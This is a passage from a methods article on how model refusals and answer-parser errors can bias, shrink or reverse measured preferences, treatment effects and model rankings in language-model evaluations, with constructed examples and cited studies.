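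Suppose 100 trials produced 48 choices of the steered task, 32 choices of the other task and 20 refusals. The measure would be 48 out of 80, or 60%, with a refusal rate of 20% reported alongside it. Leaving refusals out of the denominator has other consequences, but it prevents them from counting as choices of either task, as long as the researchers recognise them as refusals.

Some of these experiments use a judge to determine the model's choice. This should help with replies such as the one in which the model refuses task A and then sorts the list, which are easy for a reader to interpret but defeat simple text rules. Judges also make mistakes, and they must be told which measure the researchers want. If the model writes "A" and then declines, a judge could reasonably answer "A" when asked which task the model chose, but should answer "neither" when asked which task it carried out.

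A small pilot by Gilg and colleagues shows why it helps to report refusals separately. Using ten pairs of tasks, they steered Qwen-3.5-122B at six different layers and measured how far its choices moved between positive and negative steering. The changes ranged from −0.05 to +0.06, while refusal rates ranged from 12% to 20%, three to four times the rate they typically saw for Gemma-3-27B, the study's main model for steering. With so many refusals and such small effects, a parser could have created or hidden an effect by crediting more refusals to one task under positive steering than under negative steering.

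Gilg and colleagues also report that, on a set of 150 task pairs for Gemma, between 89% and 92% of replies gave a readable A or B label across five steering strengths. Some of the pairs consisted of two harmful tasks, both of which a model has good reason to refuse. The steady rate suggests that steering did not make the replies much harder to parse, but it does not show that the labels were correct.

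Another experiment presented 4,950 pairs in both orders, with five trials per order. 0.7% of cases were excluded as parse failures and 0.5% because the model's baseline choice was ambiguous. Repeated trials reduce the effect of an occasional misreading, but they help less if a model refuses the same task in similar words each time, since the parser will then repeat its mistake.

Gilg and colleagues also refitted their utilities five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks. When they removed BailBench, the benchmark of prompts that tend to provoke refusals, the utilities of the remaining 3,600 tasks correlated with the original values at 0.990, the highest correlation of the five. Any errors in trials with BailBench prompts therefore had little influence on the ranking of the other tasks. But the test can't show whether the BailBench tasks had the right scores, because it removes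 them.

Refusals can make the scores less reliable even if no parser credits them to the wrong task. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen model to have sadistic preferences and then fitted utilities to its choices. They suggest that refusals caused by this training added noise to the fit.

Wang and colleagues reduced the number of likely refusals in one experiment by filtering the tasks. They used a language model to remove harmful or poor-quality questions from a set of 40,000 from Quora, which left 34,405. They drew the real-world questions for their main comparison from this pool. Filtering should make the choices easier to parse, but the comparison then provides less information about the requests models are most likely to decline.

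The study's wider analysis still included some questions that models might resist. The study estimates that obscenity lowered a question's Elo score by 463 points with its other features held constant, which corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1 against the obscene question.

Interpreting such a result requires knowing the direction of any parsing error. If a parser credited refusals to the question the model refused, obscene questions would look more popular than they were, and the estimate would understate the aversion. If it credited refusals to the other question in the pair, the estimate would exaggerate the aversion. A reader told only that the parser has a small error rate could not tell which case applies.

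Researchers can parse the replies before choosing a measure if they record, for each reply, the label written, the task attempted, whether the model completed it, and which tasks it refused. A reply that begins with "A" and then declines would have the label A, no attempt, and a refusal of task A. The researchers can then calculate the result once from labels and once from attempts. If the two results differ, they should first read the replies in which the label and the attempt disagree.

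## How to count replies that contain no choice

Researchers have to decide how to count refusals even if the parser labels every one correctly. In the constructed experiment, 10 of the 100 control replies and 45 of the 100 treatment replies are refusals, so this decision changes the size of the measured effect.

### Four ways to count a refusal

Researchers can drop refusals, report them as a third outcome, count them against the task the model refused, or ask the model again. The table shows the result of each method on the constructed data.

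| Method | Question it answers | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop refusals | When the model makes a choice, how often is it task A? | 50/90 = 0.556 | 20/55 = 0.364 | −0.192 |
| Third outcome | Out of all trials, how often does the model choose task A? | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Count against the refused task | How often does the model turn down task A, either by choosing B or by refusing? | 50/100 = 0.50 | 80/100 = 0.80 | +0.30 |
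| Ask again | Which task does the model choose if researchers keep asking? | Needs new replies | Needs new replies | Unknown |

Under the third-outcome method, the share of task B choices falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and the share of refusals rises from 0.10 to 0.45. If a study publishes all three counts, readers can calculate the figures in the first three rows, as long as they know which task each refusal concerned.

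Treating refusals as a third label can still mislead when an evaluation measures agreement. *JudgeSense* measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when a question is reworded. If refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would agree with itself perfectly. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes refused calls from the agreement score and reports refusal rates alongside it, including how often rewording makes a judge switch between answering and refusing.

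They also separate refusals from replies that the parser can't read. On a task with medical passages, 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable replies. Counting refusals as format failures would give a failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls the model didn't refuse, the rate was 22.4%.

Counting a refusal against the refused task makes sense in a study of avoidance, but it causes problems in a utility fit. Suppose that, in 100 trials with one pair of tasks, a model chooses A twice, chooses B 8 times and refuses A 90 times. Without the refusals, A wins 20% of the choices, and its fitted utility is 0.84 units below B's. If each refusal counts as a win for B, A wins 2% and the gap grows to 2.05 units. The larger gap reflects the model's reluctance to do A, but this method also credits B with 90 wins in trials where the model didn't do B either. Kumar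 and colleagues avoid this by giving the opt-out its own utility.

For a single prompt, asking again until the model chooses gives the same expected share of A as dropping the refusals, provided each attempt is an independent sample. The two methods differ across a set of prompts, because asking again gives every prompt equal weight.

For example, suppose two prompts are each run 100 times. The first yields 80 choices of A and 20 of B, while the second yields 2 of A, 8 of B and 90 refusals. Dropping the refusals gives A 82 of 110 choices, or 75%. Repeating each prompt until it has produced 100 choices would give A about 50%.

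Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, repeated each query up to 100 times. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which allows the output to vary between attempts, as this method requires. Repetition alone wasn't enough, because in an early version of the experiments the models refused so often that the researchers couldn't interpret the accuracy data. For their main measurements, they told one provider's models to begin with a statement of compliance, and they inserted such a statement at the start of the other provider's replies. At least 93.3% of trials then gave a valid answer for every model and task. But the models gave these answers under pressure to comply, and they might choose differently without it.

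### When the denominator changes the sign

In the running example, the share of task A falls whether or not the denominator includes refusals. This isn't true of every set of counts, as the second constructed set in the following table shows.

| Constructed data | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose task A | 40 | 36 |
| Chose task B | 40 | 24 |
| Refused | 20 | 40 |
| Task A as a share of all trials | 0.40 | 0.36 |
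| Task A as a share of choices | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Every label is correct, yet the treatment lowers one share by 4 percentage points and raises the other by 10. The two are linked by

share of all trials = proportion of trials with a choice × share among choices,

which gives 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 in the control condition and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 in the treatment condition. The signs differ because the proportion of trials with a choice falls by a quarter, which outweighs the rise of a fifth in the share among choices.

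A safety team that wants to know how often the model takes on questionable work should use the share of all trials. The share among choices can change even if the model never switches from one task to the other, so it can be a misleading measure of preference. Suppose the treatment's only effect is to turn 4 choices of A and 16 choices of B into refusals. This produces the counts in the table, and the share among choices rises to 0.60 only because more of the lost choices were for B.

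Political scientists call this problem post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they exclude observations using a criterion that the treatment could have affected. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but it doesn't make the observations left after the exclusion comparable.

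Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment that closely resembles a trial with refusals. Researchers emailed election officials a question about voting, using either a Latino name or a non-Latino white name. Officials replied to 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers also compared the friendliness of the replies. Some officials may have been willing to reply only to a non-Latino white name, and their messages would affect the average friendliness for one group but not the other. The difference in reply rates avoids this problem because it uses every email.

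### Worst-case bounds

Some researchers want to know which task the model would have chosen if it had been unable to refuse. The observed replies don't show this for the trials with refusals, but they limit the possible result. Researchers find the limits by filling in the missing choices first to give the lowest possible result, then to give the highest.

| Share of task A (constructed data) | Control | Treatment |
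|---|---|---|
| If every refusal became a choice of B | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| If every refusal became a choice of A | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The lowest possible effect is the lowest treatment share minus the highest control share, or 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. The highest possible effect is the highest treatment share minus the lowest control share, or 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15. The treatment could therefore have made the model either less or more likely to choose task A if forced to choose.

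The width of this range, 0.55, is the sum of the two refusal rates, 0.10 and 0.45. More trials would reduce sampling error, which these limits do not include, but would narrow the range only if the refusal rates fell.

Such inconclusive results are common. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds often include zero. It also notes that the statistician Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often so conservative. In *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022), where some participants provided no follow-up data, the bounds on a treatment's effect on the value of production animals ranged from a loss of $38,872 to a gain of $27,665.

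An assumption about the refusals can narrow the range. In the running example, the effect is positive only if the model would have chosen A in more than 30 of the 45 treatment refusals. If researchers assume that it would have done so in at most half of them, the effect lies between −0.40 and −0.075, so it is negative. The assumption seems reasonable, since every refusal in the example turns down task A by name, but it concerns replies the model never gave. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on it.

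Another approach is to estimate the effect only for trials that would produce a choice in both conditions. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) describes a method for this that assumes the treatment has a one-way effect on whether an outcome is observed. Here, that would mean the extra sentence sometimes turns a choice into a refusal but never the reverse.

Under this assumption, the 55 treatment trials with a choice are all of the required kind, and 20 of them (0.364) chose A. The control condition has 90 trials with a choice, of which about 55 should be of this kind, but the researchers don't know which. Between 15 and 50 of those 55 could have chosen A, a share of 0.273 to 0.909. The effect therefore lies between −0.545 and +0.091, so its sign is again uncertain.

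Unlike researchers who study people, evaluators of language models can give a model the same item under both conditions without the first attempt affecting the second, then see which items produced a choice both times. *JudgeSense* uses a similar check to compare three Claude models on the medical passages, where Sonnet refused about a quarter of calls, Opus refused 5.1%, and Haiku refused none. Restricting the comparison to the 187 of 250 items that all three answered under both wordings changed each estimate by less than 0.01.

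The difference between the models therefore doesn't seem to come from the items they answered. But this check doesn't cover the verdicts Sonnet withheld. Depending on what those verdicts would have been, Sonnet's agreement with itself could have been as low as 0.486 or as high as 0.746.

### Refusals are not random

Dropping refusals can bias the results, rather than just shrink the sample, if refusals are related to the content of the tasks or to the model's preferences. Several studies have found that refusals do depend on content, and one has compared them directly with preferences.

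Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models from two providers. They first measured each model's preferences among 72 entities by asking which of two had the more positive impact on the world. They asked about each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times and turned the answers into Elo scores, which rise when an entity wins more comparisons than expected.

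In a separate experiment, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to donate it to. The researchers removed the compliance statements so that the models could refuse freely, and ran each pair three times in each order. If a reply contained no valid choice, they repeated the query, up to 100 times. They added up the repeats for each entity and compared the totals with the model's preferences.

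All five models needed more attempts when the pair included an entity they liked less. The rank correlation between preference and the number of attempts ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Pairing two disliked entities increased the number of attempts by more than the sum of their separate effects.

These correlations don't show how many trials a study would lose by dropping refusals. For Model A, raising one entity's preference score by one standard deviation reduced the expected number of attempts by about 0.3. For Model D, the reduction was between 15 and 20 attempts, and 37% of its queries reached the limit without a valid answer. The researchers counted each of these queries as 101 attempts. The correlations for the other four models remained positive when the researchers excluded Model D and all queries that reached the limit.

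The repeat counts include more than refusals. A reply was valid only if it mentioned exactly one of the two entities, so a hedged reply that named both also led to another attempt. A refusal that named only one entity could have been counted as a choice. The study is also correlational, so something else about the less-preferred entities could have caused both the low scores and the refusals.

The pattern was less consistent on another task, in which the models answered reading-comprehension questions for a user who promised to donate any prize money to a named entity. Model C again refused more often for entities it liked less (a correlation of 0.69), but Model D refused more often for entities it liked more (−0.54). Model E's refusals had no significant relationship to its preferences, and Models A and B didn't refuse. The direction of the bias on one task therefore may not hold on another.

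Refusals can also depend on the people a prompt mentions. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. When asked how it would feel about social situations, such as working with the person described, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

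Dropping refusals from a bias audit hides the difference in refusal rates, and passing them to the usual scoring tools didn't reveal it either. With refusals excluded, one judge flagged replies to the North Korean social prompts as biased 2.38 times as often as replies to the American ones. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased. Including them therefore made the treatment of the two nationalities look more equal, even though the model refused the North Korean prompts more often.

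Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in completed replies. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one refusing model and that North Korean prompts may trigger refusals related to sanctions. Even so, the example shows why counting a refusal as a harmless answer can be worse than leaving it out.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines more groups, using requests for harmful text. It counts full refusals, partial refusals and compliant replies separately and includes all three in the denominator. Among religious groups, every model refused most often when the request targeted Jews or Muslims and least often when it targeted Taoists. An analysis that excluded refusals would contain fewer texts about the groups a model more readily declines to attack, although the model has not necessarily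 treated those groups worse.

Training can also change how often a model refuses. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after training for a warmer style. On medical questions with an initial sample of 14,000, the original Llama-70B refused 633 times, the warm version 50 times and a cold version 710 times. The researchers dropped these refusals, but they counted refusals as correct on a disinformation task, presumably because declining to support a false claim is acceptable there. If the sample size applies to each version, the medical refusal rates were 4.5% for the original and 0.4% for the warm version, and refusals could change the difference in accuracy by only a few percentage points.

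Refusals are much more common in some preference studies. An early replication of Gilg and colleagues' utility-fitting method on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had refusal rates of about 35% for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal topics, and 26% for model manipulation. The replication also used linear probes, simple models trained to predict a task's utility from the language model's internal activations. The probes generally did poorly on safety topics, but they did better on a topic when their training data excluded it.

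If the probes had failed to generalise, leaving out a topic should have made their predictions for it worse. Refusals may instead have distorted the fitted utilities, so that including these tasks added noise to the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A more direct test would be to refit the utilities with refusals counted in different ways and check whether the utilities of the safety tasks changed.

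### When researchers offer a neutral option

A prompt can let the model avoid choosing without refusing. *Mind the Gap* shows how much this can affect a result. The study compares two rankings of the same 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models. One ranking is based on stated preferences, which come from asking the model directly which of two values matters more. The other is based on revealed preferences, which come from 3,000 moral dilemmas in which choosing an action counts as a win for the values that support it.

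The model must pick one of two options in the forced-choice format, but can also answer "Equal" or "Depends" in the expanded format. The researchers exclude these neutral replies from the rankings, then measure the rank correlation between a model's stated and revealed preferences.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
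| Neutral replies allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers attribute the increase to neutral options removing weak preferences. A model forced to rank privacy against justice may answer based on little more than the wording, which adds noise to the ranking. When neutral options are available, the stated ranking depends only on comparisons in which the model still takes a side.

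When the dilemmas also offer neutral options, many models use them so often that few choices remain. Some Mistral models gave neutral replies to nearly every dilemma, and the comparison excludes models with neutrality rates above 99%. A low correlation in this format could therefore mean that the model's values don't match its behaviour, or that too few choices remain to rank the values reliably.

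The format also affects a comparison between models. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models had a closer match between stated and revealed preferences when neutral replies were allowed only for stated preferences (a correlation of 0.58, p = 0.02). The correlation was not statistically significant when choices were forced for both types of preference (−0.2) or when neutral replies were allowed for both (−0.04).

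When the researchers expand the stated-preference format, they change the prompt and also leave the pairs on which the model is neutral out of the ranking. The reported correlations combine both effects. Researchers could separate them by recalculating the ranking from the original forced choices, using only the pairs on which the model later took a side. If the correlation rose by a similar amount, most of the improvement would come from leaving out the neutral pairs.

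## When parsing errors reverse the sign of an effect

Excluding refusals from the denominator can change the sign of an effect even when every label is correct. Wrong labels can also change the sign, under conditions we can derive with simple algebra.

### What a parser's errors do to a measured rate

Let p be the true share of replies in which the model chose task A. Let s be the share of those replies that the parser labels A, and let f be the share of all other replies that it also labels A, wrongly. (In medical testing, s is a test's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate.) The measured share, m, is the sum of the real choices the parser finds and the false ones it adds:

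m = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

A perfect parser has s = 1 and f = 0, so m equals p. Suppose instead that s = 0.90 and f = 0.10 in both conditions. True shares of 0.50 in the control condition and 0.20 in the treatment condition become measured shares of 0.50 and 0.26. The control share is correct only because the parser misses 5 choices of A in every 100 replies and adds 5 false ones. The effect shrinks from −0.30 to −0.24.

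When s and f are the same in both conditions, subtracting one measured share from the other removes the separate f term and leaves

measured effect = (s − f) × true effect.

Here s − f is 0.80, so 80% of the effect remains. Equal errors can therefore make a real effect harder to detect, but they reverse it only if f is greater than s, meaning the parser returns A more often when the model didn't choose A than when it did.

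Parsing errors can reverse the sign of an effect. A script that stores every A as B and every B as A has s = 0 and f = 1, which multiplies the effect by −1. A first-mention rule could come close to this if the model usually rejects one task before doing the other. If a parser returns the rejected option in a share k of replies to a two-option question, the effect is multiplied by 1 − 2k, so its sign reverses only when k exceeds one half. At the 17.1% that Rastogi found, about two thirds of the effect would remain.

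If s equals f, the measured effect is zero whatever the model does. The faulty parser in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* is an extreme case, with s = f = 1, because it read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT". It gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an initial accuracy of 100% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and would have given any other model the same score regardless of what it knew.

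False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a treatment doubles the share of replies with some harmful behaviour from 1% to 2%, and the parser finds every case but also flags 5% of harmless replies. The measured shares are then about 6.0% and 6.9%. The difference in percentage points barely changes, but the measured relative increase is about 16% instead of 100%.

### When the errors differ between conditions

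The formula for equal errors no longer applies when s or f differs between the conditions. It is then easier to work with shares of all trials:

measured share = true share + share falsely labelled A − share of A choices missed.

The measured effect is therefore the true effect plus the change in net error between the conditions. It has the wrong sign whenever that change is in the opposite direction to the true effect and larger in size. This can happen even if the parser classifies most replies correctly in both conditions, as in the constructed counts below.

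| Constructed data, 1,000 trials per condition | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chose task A | 300 | 280 |
| Other replies wrongly labelled A | 5 | 35 |
| Total labelled A | 305 | 315 |

The parser finds every real choice of A and labels 98% of the 2,000 replies correctly, but it turns a true fall of 2 percentage points into a measured rise of 1 point. With 1,000 trials per condition, the standard error is about 2 points, so researchers couldn't distinguish either effect from zero. More trials would reduce the sampling error but not the parsing error.

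A parser's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is good enough for a comparison. The required accuracy depends on the size of the effect and on how evenly the errors are spread across the conditions being compared. A 2% error rate makes little difference to a 30-point effect but may reverse a 2-point one.

Parsing errors can differ between conditions because treatments often change how a model writes as well as what it chooses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which examines what language models can report about their own computation, shows this in 19,520 measurements. The researchers asked the same question under a sham intervention, a disturbance in a random direction, and the real intervention. Replies that the parser couldn't read became more common as the disturbance grew stronger across these conditions. This pattern did not hold for Gemma-2-9B-IT, whose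 replies were unreadable least often under the random disturbance.

That study paired each treated trial with a sham trial, and more of the treated trials were unreadable. The researchers calculated the result first by dropping each unreadable trial along with its partner, then by keeping the unreadable trials and counting them as no evidence of detection. The two estimates differed most for the models whose parsing failure rates differed most between conditions. These errors are missing labels, not misattributions, but they show that an intervention can change a parser's error rate even when the parser stays the same.

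### The reversal in the running example

In the constructed experiment with a questionable task A, all 55 refusals read "I can't help with Task A." A parser that returns the first task mentioned records each one as a choice of task A. If it labels all the real choices correctly, the counts are as follows.

| Constructed data, 100 trials per condition | Control | Treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
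| Chose task A | 50 | 20 | −30 |
| Refusals credited to task A | 10 | 45 | +35 |
| Total labelled A | 60 | 65 | +5 |

The true share of task A falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but the measured share rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The sign reverses because refusals miscounted as choices of task A rise by 35 percentage points, while real choices of it fall by only 30. The treatment therefore appears to make the model slightly more willing to do questionable work, when it actually made the model much less willing.

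The parser follows the same rule in both conditions: it labels every choice of B correctly and every refusal as A. Its false-positive rate, f, still differs between conditions because f is an average over all replies that aren't choices of A, and the treatment changes the proportion of refusals among them. In the control condition, 10 of these 50 replies are refusals, so f = 0.20. In the treatment condition, 45 of 80 are refusals, so f = 0.5625. With s = 1, the formula gives the measured shares of 0.60 and 0.65.

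Testing the parser only on control replies would therefore be misleading, because it labels 90% of them correctly but only 55% of the treatment replies.

The reversal also requires the parser to misread nearly all the refusals. If it attributed a share k of them to task A and left the rest unlabelled, the measured effect would be (−30 + 35k)/100, which is negative when k is below six sevenths, or about 86%. If k were one half, the measured effect would be −0.125, which understates the true effect but has the right sign. A parser that misreads refusals will more often understate an effect than reverse it.

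With 100 trials per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect of +0.05 runs from about −0.08 to +0.18, so the researchers would probably report no clear effect. With 1,000 trials per condition and the same proportions, the interval would run from about +0.01 to +0.09, which is a statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

Crediting refusals to task A can raise a condition's measured share by at most the refusal rate in that condition. This error can therefore change the measured effect by at most the larger of the two conditions' refusal rates. If the measured effect is larger than both rates and the parser makes no other errors, the effect's sign is correct.

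The main steering result in Gilg and colleagues passes this test easily. When they steered Gemma-3-27B towards one task and away from the other, the share of responses choosing the favoured task rose from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to about 0.99 at the most positive. Their comparison with Qwen implies that Gemma refused roughly 5% of the time, so refusals could not have produced so large a change. The effects in their Qwen pilot are much smaller and do not pass the test.

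### Whether showing both orders helps

Researchers often present each pair of tasks in both orders, so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for a preference for a task. Whether this also protects against misattributed refusals depends on how the parser assigns each refusal to a task.

Suppose the parser counts every refusal as a choice of the task shown first, as a mention rule tends to do when the model refuses both. Suppose also that half the trials in each condition show the questionable task first, and that the order doesn't affect the model's real choices or refusals.

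| Share labelled as choosing the questionable task (constructed) | Control | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable task first | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Questionable task second | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Both orders pooled | 0.55 | 0.425 | −0.125 |

Pooling the orders restores the right sign, but the effect is still less than half its true size. Refusals now count as choices of the questionable task in only half of the trials, which halves the error. The pooled effect would still reverse if half of the rise in refusals exceeded the fall in real choices.

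The two orders also give very different results, +0.05 and −0.30. A gap this large would alert researchers to a problem if they looked at each order separately, but it isn't visible in the pooled figure.

In the running example, the error instead follows the task's name, so the measured shares are 0.60 and 0.65 in each order and in the pooled data. Pooling the orders doesn't cancel the error, and the agreement between them could make the wrong result look more reliable.

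The random order that Gilg and colleagues used in their utility measurements would therefore not protect against a parser of this kind.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe a related problem with pooling the two orders. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B, and collected 40 replies per dilemma, with the labels swapped in half of them. They scored how one-sided each model's choices were from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (the same choice every time).

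On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 replies under each order of the options. Since B stood for a different option each time, pooling the two orders gave each option exactly 50%, the same result as for a model indifferent between them. The researchers call this a position-lock. They recommend reporting how many items get the same majority letter in both orders and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. With 20 replies per order, an indifferent model would appear locked on about 34% of items, or 6 of the 18. Opus appeared locked on 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18.

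The researchers found that one position-lock came from their own parser rather than from the model. If a reply didn't begin with A or B, the parser counted any "A" or "B" elsewhere in it as the model's choice, including letters in ordinary prose and error messages. When they changed the rule to accept only replies that began with A or B, 40 of the 719 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer counted as choices. Of these, 26 came from one dilemma, where the model had written things like "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B".

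Such a refusal mentions A and B in the same order whichever way the options are labelled, so the old rule presumably tended to return the same letter each time. Haiku therefore seemed locked on a dilemma that it had mostly declined to answer. Under the strict rule, only 13 valid replies remained and the lock disappeared.

This error is closer to the running example than Rastogi's is, because the parser found choices in replies that contained none. It didn't reverse an effect, and Haiku's overall one-sidedness score rose only from 0.73 to 0.77. The number of locked dilemmas didn't change, because a different dilemma now met the definition, so checking that total wouldn't have revealed the error.

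### How the error carries into fitted utilities

Utilities fitted to wrong labels will also be wrong. In another constructed example, a model sees the same pair of tasks, one harmful and one benign, 100 times. It chooses the harmful task 5 times, chooses the benign task 40 times and refuses the harmful task 55 times. If the refusals are excluded, the model chooses the harmful task in 5 of 45 cases, and the fitted utility of the harmful task is about 1.22 units below that of the benign task. If the parser counts the refusals as choices of the harmful task, that task is recorded as chosen in 60 of 100 cases, and its fitted utility is about 0.25 units above that of the benign task.

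The task the model refused more than half the time now ranks above the one it usually chose. The refusals also make the estimate look more precise, because the fit counts them as 55 additional observations.

The error can also affect results for tasks the model never refused. Suppose the same harmful task is paired with a second benign task that the model prefers to the first, so it refuses less often and picks the benign task instead.

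| Constructed data | Chose harmful | Chose benign | Refused | Harmful minus benign, refusals left out | Harmful minus benign, refusals credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task with sorting words | 5 | 40 | 55 | −1.22 | +0.25 |
| Harmful task with writing a poem | 5 | 85 | 10 | −1.59 | −1.04 |

If the study never compares the two benign tasks directly, their relative scores depend on how each does against the harmful one. Excluding the refusals puts writing a poem 0.37 units above sorting words. Crediting them to the harmful task widens the gap to 1.29 units. This more than triples the apparent preference for writing a poem, even though the parser read every choice of either benign task correctly. Direct comparisons between the two would reduce the distortion, because the scores would then be fitted to those comparisons as well as to the false results.

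Treatment effects on utilities can reverse just as effects on shares can. In the running example, the treatment lowers the utility of task A relative to task B by 0.49 units when the analysis leaves out refusals. Crediting refusals to task A makes the treatment appear to raise that relative utility by 0.13 units.

Researchers can check a set of utilities against cases where they are confident which way the preference should go. If a parser counted most refusals as choices of the task they named, the requests a model refuses most often would probably score too high. Gilg and colleagues found harmful requests at the bottom of their ranking, so a large error of this kind is unlikely, but a smaller one could still have raised those requests' scores without moving them off the bottom.

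Gilg and colleagues also report a sign change as a finding. They used a probe trained on Gemma's utilities to score the model's activations as it processed harmful and benign responses that the researchers supplied. Under the default assistant, harmful responses scored 4.52 units lower than benign ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, harmful responses scored 1.15 units higher.

Parsing errors probably don't explain this reversal, because the final comparison uses activations, not parsed replies. Errors in the original choices could have distorted the probe, but both cases used the same probe.

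### Comparisons between models

The same algebra applies to comparisons between two models, with each model taking the place of a condition. On a test of skill, p is a model's true accuracy and s is the share of its correct answers that the parser recognises. If the parser rarely scores a wrong answer as correct, f is close to zero and the measured accuracy is roughly sp. A more accurate model then ranks below a less accurate one if its lower s outweighs its lead in accuracy.

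The failure rates in *BERT-as-a-Judge* show how large this handicap can be. On GPQA, the text rule found no answer in 25.0% of replies from Ministral-3 8B and 3.6% of replies from Gemma-3 27B. As a hypothetical example, suppose their true accuracies were 45% and 36%, and that the failures were equally common among right and wrong answers. The models would then score about 34% and 35%, so Ministral's 9-point lead would become a 1-point deficit.

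The parsing rule can fail so much more often on one model's replies than on another's that their scores can't be compared. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it failed on 97.6% of replies from EuroLLM 1.7B and 0.0% of those from EuroLLM 9B.

Parsing errors can also be confined to one model because of how it writes. When *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* re-extracted labels from about 93,000 ratings and 96,000 choices, it found systematic errors in only one of the models in its main set, grok-4.3, which sometimes answered before explaining. But even if each of the 14 misread ratings that passed the range check had moved by the full 100 points of the scale, the model's average over 2,400 trials would have changed by less than 0.6 points. The errors could therefore reverse a single rating, but not a sizeable difference between models.

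A much larger correction took place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The leaderboard's MATH-Hard section contained 1,324 difficult maths problems. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the model had to end its reply with a set sentence giving the final answer. A program extracted the answer, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct answer.

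Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents failures in finding, parsing and comparing answers. The leaderboard's grading program missed answers in a typeset box and answers introduced by a sentence other than the expected one. It couldn't parse some intervals, percentages and matrices. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the single value 0, producing a wrong label rather than a missing one. Even with correctly extracted answers, it didn't treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal.

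The company replaced the program with a new parser, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. Scores rose by an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The largest gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), where answers are often sets or matrices, and some models gained nearly 90 points on those topics.

The gains were very uneven, so they could change the ranking of the models. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box. If the new scores are right, the old parser recognised less than half of the correct answers from the Qwen models and little more than a third of those from DeepSeek. At that rate, a typical DeepSeek model would have needed almost three times the accuracy of a model that followed the format perfectly to get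 the same score.

The rescoring changed much of the top 20 on MATH-Hard, where Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, followed almost entirely by models derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other subjects, the top four stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. Many pairs of models must therefore have changed order, reversing the sign of the difference between their scores.

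The old scores reflected skill at following the examples' format, but they were a poor guide to mathematical ability, which the section was meant to test. The new scores are very probably better, though the post gives only examples of repaired errors, not an error rate against hand labels. In one example, the boxed answer is 41 but the extracted value is 4, which may be a misprint or a remaining parsing error.

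Won and colleagues found a smaller reversal of this kind before they published their results. A parsing fault on one provider's connection gave Gemini-2.5-flash a one-sidedness score of 0.11. When they collected the replies again through a clean connection, the score was 0.80. The correction moved Gemini from the second least one-sided of the nine models, well below Opus at 0.34, to the second most one-sided. They discovered the fault only because they had stored the raw replies.

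These reversals concern differences between models. The closest published cases involving experimental effects are less severe. Rastogi's parser changed how many contrasts were statistically significant, and Haiku's refusals changed which dilemma appeared locked. It follows from the arithmetic that misattributed refusals can reverse a treatment effect, but the example here is constructed.

### When the question itself has a reversed label

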